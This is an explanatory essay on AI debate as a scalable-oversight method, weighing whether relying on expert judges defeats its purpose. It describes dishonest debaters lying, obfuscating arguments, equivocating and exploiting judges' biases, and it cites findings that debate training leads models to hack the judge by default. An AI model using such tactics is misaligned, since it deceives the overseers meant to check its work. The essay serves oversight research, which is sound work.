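# Whether relying on expert judges undermines the premise of scalable oversight

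## The objection to expert judges and the roles experts can play

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a supervisor check AI work that the supervisor could not produce or verify alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as supervision that stays reliable after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Researchers proposed it in 2018 so that a fairly weak judge could supervise much stronger systems. One objection to using specialists in the subject as judges, though they seem the prudent choice, is that the questions will eventually be too hard for them as well.

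In 2025, for example, the physicist Steve Hsu announced a paper in *Physics Letters B*. Hsu writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that its core equations came from OpenAI's model GPT-5. The paper offers a mathematical criterion for whether quantum mechanics remains compatible with relativity when its equations are made nonlinear. The question is whether that criterion is right.

A layperson has no way to begin checking Hsu's paper, and even a physicist in the field needs time. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London first complained, in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. After looking more closely, he raised a more serious objection. He argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the criterion tests whether the theory's Hamiltonian (the quantity that governs how a system changes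 over time) is local, and cannot detect whether the theory is nonlinear. If he is right, a journal published a test of the wrong property, and a specialist needed a second look to notice. Hsu himself warns that working with AI means mistakes that even experts can miss, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

For some questions, there may be no expert who can judge the answer. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, imagines asking a model that can combine more information than any human to suggest candidate drug molecules for a new disease. An unreliable answer would be useless, and no one could tell by inspection whether the answer was reliable.

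### How a debate works

Suppose two AI systems, often copies of the same model, debated whether Hsu's criterion works. The debaters usually know more than the judge, who may be a person or a model. They take turns, and each can attack what the other has written. The judge then picks a winner. In the version that Bowman describes, the judge gives a degree of confidence, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, its advocate gets a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. The verdict therefore settles the question and also affects how the debaters argue in later debates.

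Why would this favour the truth? Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, state the hope as a hypothesis, that the best play in such a game yields true and useful answers. A judge can often follow an argument that he or she could not have invented, and can often check a fact once someone has pointed to it. An honest debater supplies the pointing. (The 2018 proposal also gave the game a formal treatment, borrowed from complexity theory.)

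Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer before the judge. In the standard version, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, the experimenters tell the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is correct half the time. Consultancy stands in for the ordinary practice of training a model on human approval of its answers. To score the judge's verdicts, the experimenters also need a ground truth, which is the answer they treat as correct and do not show the judge.

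### Why anyone wants an expert on the bench

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out that when one debater exposes a flaw in the other's argument, it helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. They list several ways a judge might go wrong, including preferring longer answers and taking technical-sounding language as a sign of rigour even where it adds nothing.

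Philosophers studied this difficulty long before anyone wanted to train AI systems this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who hears two rival experts could justifiably believe one over the other. Much of what the experts assert will be what he calls "esoteric", meaning that it belongs to their specialty and the novice cannot personally tell whether it is true. In the physics debate, the critic says that a nonlinear theory with a local Hamiltonian would pass the test. A layperson can see why that would be damaging, since a test of nonlinear theories ought to respond to nonlinearity. But when the other debater replies that the critic got the calculation wrong, the layperson cannot tell who is right.

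Goldman thinks that a novice can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows the subject better. He calls this indirect justification, because it relies on the speakers' performance. In direct justification, listeners accept the conclusion because they can see that the premises are true and support it. Goldman is cautious about indirect justification because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training a model to win debates closely resembles such a market. If training rewards whatever convinces the judge, the outward signs of mastery are among the first things we should expect it to produce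 in both debaters.

An expert judge is supposed to be able to evaluate the debaters' arguments directly. A physicist can redo a disputed calculation, or at least see which debater's version is sloppy. Goldman observes that when scientists assess one another, they start from their own opinions about the subject, which novices lack. Those opinions make experts attractive as judges, but a judge who relies on their own opinion of the answer may not have needed the debate.

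### The objection

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Scalable oversight exists for questions that no human can check directly.
2. The reason to choose an expert as judge is that he or she can nearly check the answer directly.
3. As AI systems improve, some questions will exceed every expert.
4. So choosing experts as judges postpones the problem and does not solve it.

This argument is a reconstruction from parts scattered across the literature, and no single author should be held to all of it. The first premise closely follows Bowman's (2023) slides, which give the goal as answering factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. The second is close to Irving and Askell's remark that debate is interesting only if the debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge. The third draws on their mention of questions that need deeper expertise than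 any human has.

The first premise is stronger than some researchers would accept. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say only that it may become difficult for humans to judge AI actions efficiently, which leaves room for answers that a specialist could check in a month but not in an afternoon. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael defines the problem relative to the supervisor, as how to give good feedback on work that "I" cannot do or check myself. On that definition, an expert judge is acceptable if the question is beyond that expert, and the objection applies fully only if "no human" means no human at all.

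The third step also doesn't establish the conclusion. Debate is supposed to help judges answer questions they couldn't answer alone. If it does, an expert helped by two strong debaters can answer some questions that no expert could answer alone. The conclusion follows only if some important questions are too hard for experts even with that help, which is quite possible. Bowman concedes that his approach fails wherever the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. But that limit applies to all human judges, so it would be odd to hold it against experts in particular.

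### Two claims inside the objection

People persuaded by the objection may have either of two complaints in mind. Both concern the premise of scalable oversight, understood here as the claim that a supervisor can reliably judge work beyond their unaided ability.

According to the *evidence claim*, experiments with expert judges do not test the premise. If a physicist reads a debate about a physics problem and picks the right side, the debate may have helped, or the physicist may already have known the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, take the relevant cases to be those in which people assess matters outside their expertise, and they insist on recording what judges believe before the debate begins. This second precaution suggests a limit to the claim, since the problem is that a judge may already know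 the answer, whatever their credentials. An experimenter who measures how well experts do unaided, and picks questions on which they do badly, can still learn something from expert judges.

The *deployment claim* is that a scheme abandons the premise if it still needs experts when people rely on it in practice. Bowman and colleagues can sound as if they agree, since they hope for techniques trustworthy enough that "we will no longer need the experts". So can Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, who looked in *Writeup* for ways that non-expert evaluators could get correct answers from experts.

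Michael's talk, by contrast, supports using laypeople in experiments and experts in deployment. Researchers commonly test oversight by sandwiching, an experimental design in which non-experts oversee a model and more knowledgeable people supply the standard for scoring them. If a method lifts non-experts to expert level, Michael argues, that is evidence that the same method would give experts reliable answers at a superhuman level. This extrapolation is open to doubt, because people already have the knowledge that separates experts from laypeople but not the knowledge that lies beyond experts. Still, someone who reasons like Michael can fully accept the evidence claim and reject the deployment claim. It also matters whether a scheme *needs* experts or only works better with them. Bowman wants judges to have every resource they could reasonably be given, as long as they still have to rely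 on the debaters.

### Who the expert is, and what the expertise consists of

"Expert" does not always mean the judge in this literature, and the objection applies quite differently depending on where the expert sits.

When the expert is the judge, the second premise applies directly. But a paper that includes an "expert judge" may not be relying on that judge for supervision. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) uses the term for a judge who can read the full text that the debaters are arguing about. It includes this judge to estimate the best score a non-expert could hope for. The judges whose supervision it tests do not see the text.

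Experts can also be the debaters. Irving and Askell suggested having two specialists debate in front of a layperson, with one assigned to lie, at a time when AI systems could not yet hold such a debate in natural language. Barnes and colleagues likewise treat expert debaters as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. The objection does not apply to these experts, because they are the ones being supervised, and more expertise on their part makes the judge's task harder. The "experts" in the title of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, are also the debaters.

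Finally, experts can be the source of the ground truth. Irving and Askell point out that debate is meant to settle questions that have no other source of truth, but that without such a source nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers somebody knows. In Bowman and colleagues' design, experts evaluate the non-experts' results only at the end of the experiment, so they give the judge no help. Relying on experts still limits the evidence, because an experiment of this kind cannot score verdicts on questions that no expert can answer.

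A judge's absolute ability is distinct from the capability gap, which is how much more able the debater is than the judge at the task. Replacing a lay judge with a physicist raises the judge's ability but narrows the gap. The higher ability is an advantage if there is a judge threshold, a level of ability below which debate misleads and above which it helps. But the narrower gap makes it harder to test whether oversight survives a large one, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) takes significant gaps to be the setting for which people want scalable oversight. If the debaters improve enough, however, a physicist may be as far behind them as the layperson was behind earlier ones, despite having higher absolute ability. Instead of a gap in ability, experimenters often create an information gap by withholding from the judge a text that the debaters can read. Michael, Mahdi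 and colleagues acknowledge that this captures only a limited notion of expertise, and that it is unclear how the results would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasive skill.

The other distinction is between knowing a subject and being good at weighing arguments. Irving and Askell warn that a person may have one without the other. Knowledge of one field often doesn't carry over to another, but skill at evaluating arguments might. They hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who beat many professionals at predicting world events. The second premise of the objection does not hold for a superjudge, who would be chosen for careful reasoning and might know no physics. A question beyond the knowledge of physicists would not in itself make such a judge useless, but the judge could still fail in other ways. Bowman worries that people may have blind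 spots, kinds of argument on which they keep making the same mistake however often they are corrected. A judge with a blind spot could go wrong even on questions well within human knowledge.

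## The 2018 debate proposal and what it asks of a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then argue in short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are mainly for training. Once the agents have learned to win, a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

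In the proposal's first example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A hasty judge might stop there and choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, because each agent attacks the weakest point in the other's last statement. The debate follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both agents play as well as possible, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree, since an agent with a better line would have taken it.

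The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in the debate game. They don't claim to have proved this, and they write that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope that honesty will be the best strategy and that agents will find that strategy by playing against copies of themselves.

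The board game Go shows why a weak judge might be enough. If AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, recommends a move, only a player of roughly the same strength could tell by looking whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on to the end of the game. A novice can then pick the winner by counting the score, without needing to know why the move was good.

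Go is a favorable example for debate because everyone agrees on how to count the score. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, contrast it with debates about where to eat or which immigration policy is better, where a misleading argument might let a lie beat the correct answer.

### How far debate extends a weak judge

To define precisely what the judge gains from debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H, which takes a statement and returns "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. Theorists use this as a rough criterion for whether a computation is feasible. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

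Working alone, H can answer questions in the class P, which are those that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If an agent may give H a piece of evidence, called a witness, H can also confirm "yes" answers to questions in NP, because each of these answers has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is very hard to find. For example, a large sudoku can take a very long time to fill in, but anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a completed grid.

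When an opponent can reply, Alice makes a statement x, Bob answers with y, and Alice wins only if some x survives every y that Bob could choose. In symbols, the answer to a question q is "yes" when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the same judge settle a wider class of questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

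The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal debate solves the problem. The proof fits the judge to the problem, whereas human judges are not designed for the problems they are given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls the step from this theorem to human supervision of such powerful models "tempting", and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Irving and colleagues themselves call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to cover all of PSPACE.

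### Counting the primes up to 16

One example in the 2018 proposal is counting all the primes in a range too large to search. In a small version of the same debate, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half in which she has lied, and she must then split that half's count in the same way.

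| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her two halves have to add up to her total, so at least one of them must be false, and Bob would have chosen that one. If she had given the correct count of six, Bob would have had no false half to choose. The judge only adds small numbers and checks whether one number is prime at the end. Thirty halvings would be enough for a range up to a billion.

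A child who knows the three times table could judge this debate as well as a number theorist. But if the judge believes that 15 is prime, Alice wins with her false count of seven. An honest Alice who says six loses, because Bob can steer the debate to 15 and the judge will conclude that she missed a prime. Training would therefore teach both agents to answer seven. The winning total follows from the judge's verdicts on single numbers, so it is reliably correct only if those verdicts are.

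The theorem sets no upper limit on the judge's ability, so a judge who knows more than the debate requires does not violate the premise. The premise does require that every dispute can end in a claim the judge can check. Debate is meant for questions beyond every expert, but the premise fails if the *final claims* are beyond every expert too. In the dispute over Hsu's physics paper, a debate might come down to one line of algebra, which a good student could check, or to whether the paper uses the right notion of locality, which would call for a specialist.

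To show how a judge might check a final claim in a field she doesn't know, Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that the conclusion follows, and can rule against Alice if Alice accepts the premises and denies the conclusion.

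Irving and colleagues rightly expect readers to find this example unsettling. In category theory, "unique" usually means unique up to isomorphism, so that any two candidates are interchangeable without being identical. Leaving out this qualification does no harm in the example, but in another argument a debater could use one sense of the word in a premise and the other in the conclusion. A category theorist would probably catch the switch, but a lay judge would need the other debater to both catch and explain it. Irving and colleagues also worry about arguments that need unfamiliar methods of reasoning, because a debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method is sound.

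### When the judge makes mistakes

Unlike the algorithm H, people sometimes misapply their own rules. They tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues introduced the idea of a judge threshold, a level of judging ability above which they suppose only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. They don't know whether people are above it, and researchers later took up that question in trials with human judges. Their remedies for judges below the threshold include polling several people, selecting those who score well on open-mindedness, changing the instructions, training the judges, and learning which questions to keep away from them, but not recruiting specialists in the subject.

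The paper's one formal experiment gives an idea of how an imperfect judge fails. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, committed to rival labels, and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The classifier got 59.4% of images right from random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. The lies that still worked clustered around particular digits, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The agents found the judge's weak spots because they chose their pixels by a search with full access to it. When the liar didn't have to commit to a label in advance, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

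Carro and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people, too, through their prior beliefs and biases. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the debaters are restricted. Word limits prevented hacking in those experiments, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

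Even a perfectly accurate judge can reach the wrong answer if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game in which debaters can only reveal individual facts about the world. The judge updates correctly on each fact and can verify any one of them, but can take in only a limited number. Honest answers win if each debater has time to reveal every fact that matters. With less time, the result can be badly wrong. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of a hundred tossed coins came up heads, a judge who has seen ninety-nine of them still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly.

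The prime-counting debate avoids this difficulty because Alice can make claims about totals and Bob can challenge them. The judge does not need to see all the numbers as long as Bob can find the false total.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on tests of debate in which people played both the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that something was wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

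*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) works through an example that again uses primes. Some quick tests show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. For instance, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, but the remainder would be 1 if 15 were prime. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob has run a quick test, so he knows that she is lying. But to know which range she is lying about, he would have to find a factor, and nobody has a feasible method for that (a widely used form of encryption depends on this). So he guesses a range, Alice splits it, he guesses again, and the debate almost certainly ends on a number that doesn't divide the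 original, just as Alice said.

Even the best number theorist alive would not change the outcome of this debate as its judge, because the final claim is true and an expert will confirm it. An expert who ignored the debate and ran the quick test would get the right answer, but would then be doing the work alone. Obfuscation therefore threatens the premise more than a shortage of experts does, because making the judge better at checking final claims does not help Bob find the right one. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case for the UK AI Security Institute draws on this theory, name obfuscation as the primary way debate might fail to reproduce the computation its designers intended.

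### Two ways to stop obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. Because the whole argument is written out, Bob can find a flaw by working through it. He points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater never has to do much more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument grows.

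One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Under the plan, Alice must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she must state how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw, say three in four. If Bob disputes her figure, human raters consider the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

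The protocol can therefore cope with raters who disagree, but not with raters who mostly make the same mistake. In the mathematics, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that returns answers, and the correct conclusion is whatever follows from those answers. If most raters miss a flaw that a statistician would spot, an honest Alice has to predict that they will miss it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate would still work if the oracle were wrong about some questions. The risk of shared mistakes is a good reason to want experts among the raters.

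Two further conditions apply. First, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to small shifts in human judgement. If a one-point change in the probability of each answer could move the final probability by up to K points, the number of judgements needed grows with the square of K. Even with K fixed at 1, the formula in the published protocol calls for millions of samples of the disputed judgement. Second, Alice must be able to write the argument out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human could judge may be far too long for any AI to produce, even when a version that an AI could judge is short.

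Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, goes back to splitting claims into parts but makes Bob's job easier. He assigns a probability to each part instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to say where he is wrong and whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose she has split a claim into ten parts, one is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and her reward is correspondingly small. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

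Bob can spread doubt over a sound argument too, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives a little doubt about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing. If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. For a proof with a thousand necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error at each step could make failure certain if no two errors ever occurred together. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid rewarding false ones, which seems the better choice for a safety method but would be a drawback in mathematics.

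The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The corrected theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs not much more computing power than Alice. It doesn't provide a way to train him, because the procedure that constructs him in the proof uses the true answers. The guarantee also holds on average over questions, not for every debate. A human still judges the last round, and the theorem treats that judgement as the truth.

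### How much of the debate the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, especially experts' time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They show that for essentially every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number only needs to grow logarithmically with the length of the input.

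The debaters do the judge's reasoning as well. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step that a judge would take in reaching a verdict, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named and checks its two input bits and one output bit. Naming one of s steps takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. The paper gives around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is close to the theoretical minimum. If the number of steps were the cube of the input length, the formula would still give only about 63 bits.

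Under these assumptions, hardly anyone would need an expert judge, because the judge only has to look up an entry and check a single logical operation. But because so few bits decide the outcome, a judge who misreads one may reverse the verdict. The model also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step and obfuscation never arises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems both debaters with limited computing power and questions that depend on human values.

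### Checking a single AI

The scheme needs two AI systems because it relies on human judgement. For problems stated in precise mathematical terms, one is enough, because a 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE statement. The theorem does not hold when the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement, but adding an opponent restores the result.

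Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, want to do without the opponent because they doubt that two models will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. They cite a proof that no general method for verifying an answer without an opponent can exist. If a conclusion rests on thousands of human judgements and a single wrong one would overturn it, the verifier has to check them all. Spot checks are enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgements change. If the output can survive changes to 1% of the judgements, their most efficient protocol needs on the order of a hundred checks, however many judgements the AI relied on. They prove a similar result for black boxes with a simple algebraic structure, an assumption that suits a database better than a human expert.

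Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should help with slips but not with a misconception most of the people share, where a panel of experts might again do better than a panel of laypeople.

In all these protocols, the human supplies judgements that count as correct, and a flawless algorithm does the verifying. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the verifier is a person who can make mistakes. This reviewer questions a single AI system, accepts its claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Suppose the system claims that a conference timetable has no conflicts, when it actually violates a tenth of its thousands of requirements. If the reviewer checks 29 requirements at random and makes no mistakes, the false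 claim has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. But a true claim must also pass all 29 checks. If the reviewer gets one check in a hundred wrong, about a quarter of sound timetables could be rejected. At one mistake in a thousand, about 3% could be.

In this model, how reliably a person carries out a check depends on their expertise, the effort they spend on it and the mental load it imposes. Fatigue limits how many checks they can make. A person who would fail to check a whole argument at once may succeed at a series of small checks with the same total effort. Zhang and colleagues used a second AI system as the reviewer in their simulations, so they have not measured how often human reviewers make mistakes.

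## Trials with informed debaters and uninformed human judges

Only experiments can show how often people misjudge a debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed trials in which people play every role. Two specialists, one of whom lies, debate before a layperson. Researchers who study how people use computers had long used a similar method, with a person standing in for a machine that nobody had built yet.

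A trial with informed debaters and an uninformed judge needs a question whose answer the judge doesn't know and a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The debaters have to know more than the judge, and a full proof of the right answer has to be too long for the debate, or one debater could write it out. The judge also needs something to check. If two people watch a coin land and disagree about how it landed, nothing more they say will help a judge who didn't see it. These conditions rule out a judge who is an expert on the question, though experts might still have a role when people rely on debate in practice.

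Skilled liars are harder to find than skilled honest debaters, because most scientists have only practised telling the truth. Irving and Askell want to know whether honesty wins when both sides debate as well as possible. If an honest debater beats a clumsy liar, we learn little about debates between AI systems, which may lie fluently if lying helps them win.

### The judge threshold

Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. Some judges will drop a prejudice once someone points it out, and debate should make their verdicts better than their unaided opinions. Other judges accept anything that confirms what they already believe. Debaters who train on such a judge will learn to make arguments that confirm those beliefs, so the debate could leave the judge more biased than before.

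Majority voting amplifies in much the same way. If voters make their mistakes independently, adding more of them helps when each is right more than half the time and does harm when each is wrong more than half the time. With nine voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that figure falls to about 27%. Under the threshold hypothesis, debate has a similar tipping point somewhere on the scale of judging ability.

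Nobody has a formula for that threshold. In a footnote, Irving and Askell call it "only intuition" and add that the range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If it varies that much, there is no general answer to whether physicists, or people, are good enough judges. Experimenters have since looked for a threshold by using AI models of different strengths as judges.

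Expertise might not make a judge good enough to meet the threshold. Irving and Askell mention evidence that specialist knowledge reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They suggest selecting judges by their verdicts, for example by checking whether these match the verdicts of other judges or of people who had longer to think. This check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so in principle it could work even on questions that no expert can answer.

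### Two computer-science debates before laypeople

Irving and Askell tried a few debates of this kind informally at OpenAI. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP is roughly what P becomes if the algorithm may flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. The debaters could point to a short part of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question.

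The debaters had very little exchange with the judge, because tone of voice or a long pause might have given the liar away. Several more laypeople then read the finished transcript. But even the lay judge who had been in the room believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding but never realised what the judge was thinking.

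A computer scientist would probably have understood the question, but so might a layperson who could ask what it meant. The misreading is therefore weak evidence that judges need to be experts. The experimenters restricted the conversation to keep the test fair, which removed the judge's best chance of noticing the mistake.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some input to a given logical circuit makes its output true. The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm that would need only about 10,000 steps for a circuit with 100 inputs. The honest debater replied that the time almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

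The debaters eventually focused on one step in the liar's algorithm. A quantum state has a number called an amplitude for each possible outcome, and the square of the amplitude is that outcome's probability. The liar's step took a little amplitude from one outcome and added the same amount to another. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater used theirs to establish that the probabilities must always add up to 1.

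A layperson can check the objection with a calculator. If the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.6, their squares are 0.64 and 0.36, which add to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first amplitude to the second makes both 0.7, and the squares then add to 0.98. The liar answered that a measurement after each step would correct the total, and the honest debater pointed out that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement.

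All the judges identified the liar, including those who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell warn against treating the transcript as real data, and one debate among colleagues can't establish much. But this technical dispute did end in a claim the judge could check, as the theory of debate requires.

### Physics puzzles and better judges

Barnes and colleagues worked on the same problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They reasoned that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. If debate could give the physicist a reason to be honest, something similar might work for an AI system that knows more physics than anyone.

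Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water, which is the amount of water it melts into, and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one.

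At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They would compare the workers' verdicts with two baselines: what judges thought before reading anything, and what they thought after reading a single explanation, which might be wrong. But the workers tended to finish as quickly as possible, and the team suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters.

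The team then replaced the workers with very able, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Instead of trying to beat a baseline, the team set a stricter target, which was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, which was also quicker to test for than a small statistical difference.

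The able judges could do little about the way the liars argued. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether a melting iceberg would still leave the water level unchanged if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The liar understood the question but pretended not to, then asked a different one to regain control of the conversation. In other debates, the liar broke the problem down in a misleading way even though every individual claim was true. The judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and often saw them repeat their best points.

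These judges were intelligent, but the trials deliberately avoided people with expertise in the subject. A physicist would have solved the ice-cube puzzle alone, so the team would have learned nothing about debate. The trials showed that even an intelligent judge with plenty of time may not reach the right answer if the honest debater can't force the dishonest one to defend the weak point in their argument.

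### Rules against evasion

To stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject, Barnes and colleagues made the debate narrower with each round, much as in the prime-counting debate. In each round, the debaters support their positions with two to four smaller claims, all within 250 characters. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. The rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, to make the test harder for the honest one.

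The judges were told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything both sides agreed on and rule against a debater who had clearly lied. This is much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other, and it doesn't require knowledge of physics.

But narrowing the debate made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air pocket, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice together with the air, its displacement doesn't increase. Whichever part of the argument the honest debater attacked, the liar picked the meaning that made that part true.

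A physicist would probably notice the switch, but a judge new to the idea of displacement has to learn it from the 250-character messages of two people who disagree, one of them in bad faith. Barnes and colleagues note that volume and displacement are fairly easy concepts, and they expect the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

Their answer was cross-examination, in which the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. If it says "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If the copy gives different answers on different occasions, the honest debater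 can show the judge the inconsistency.

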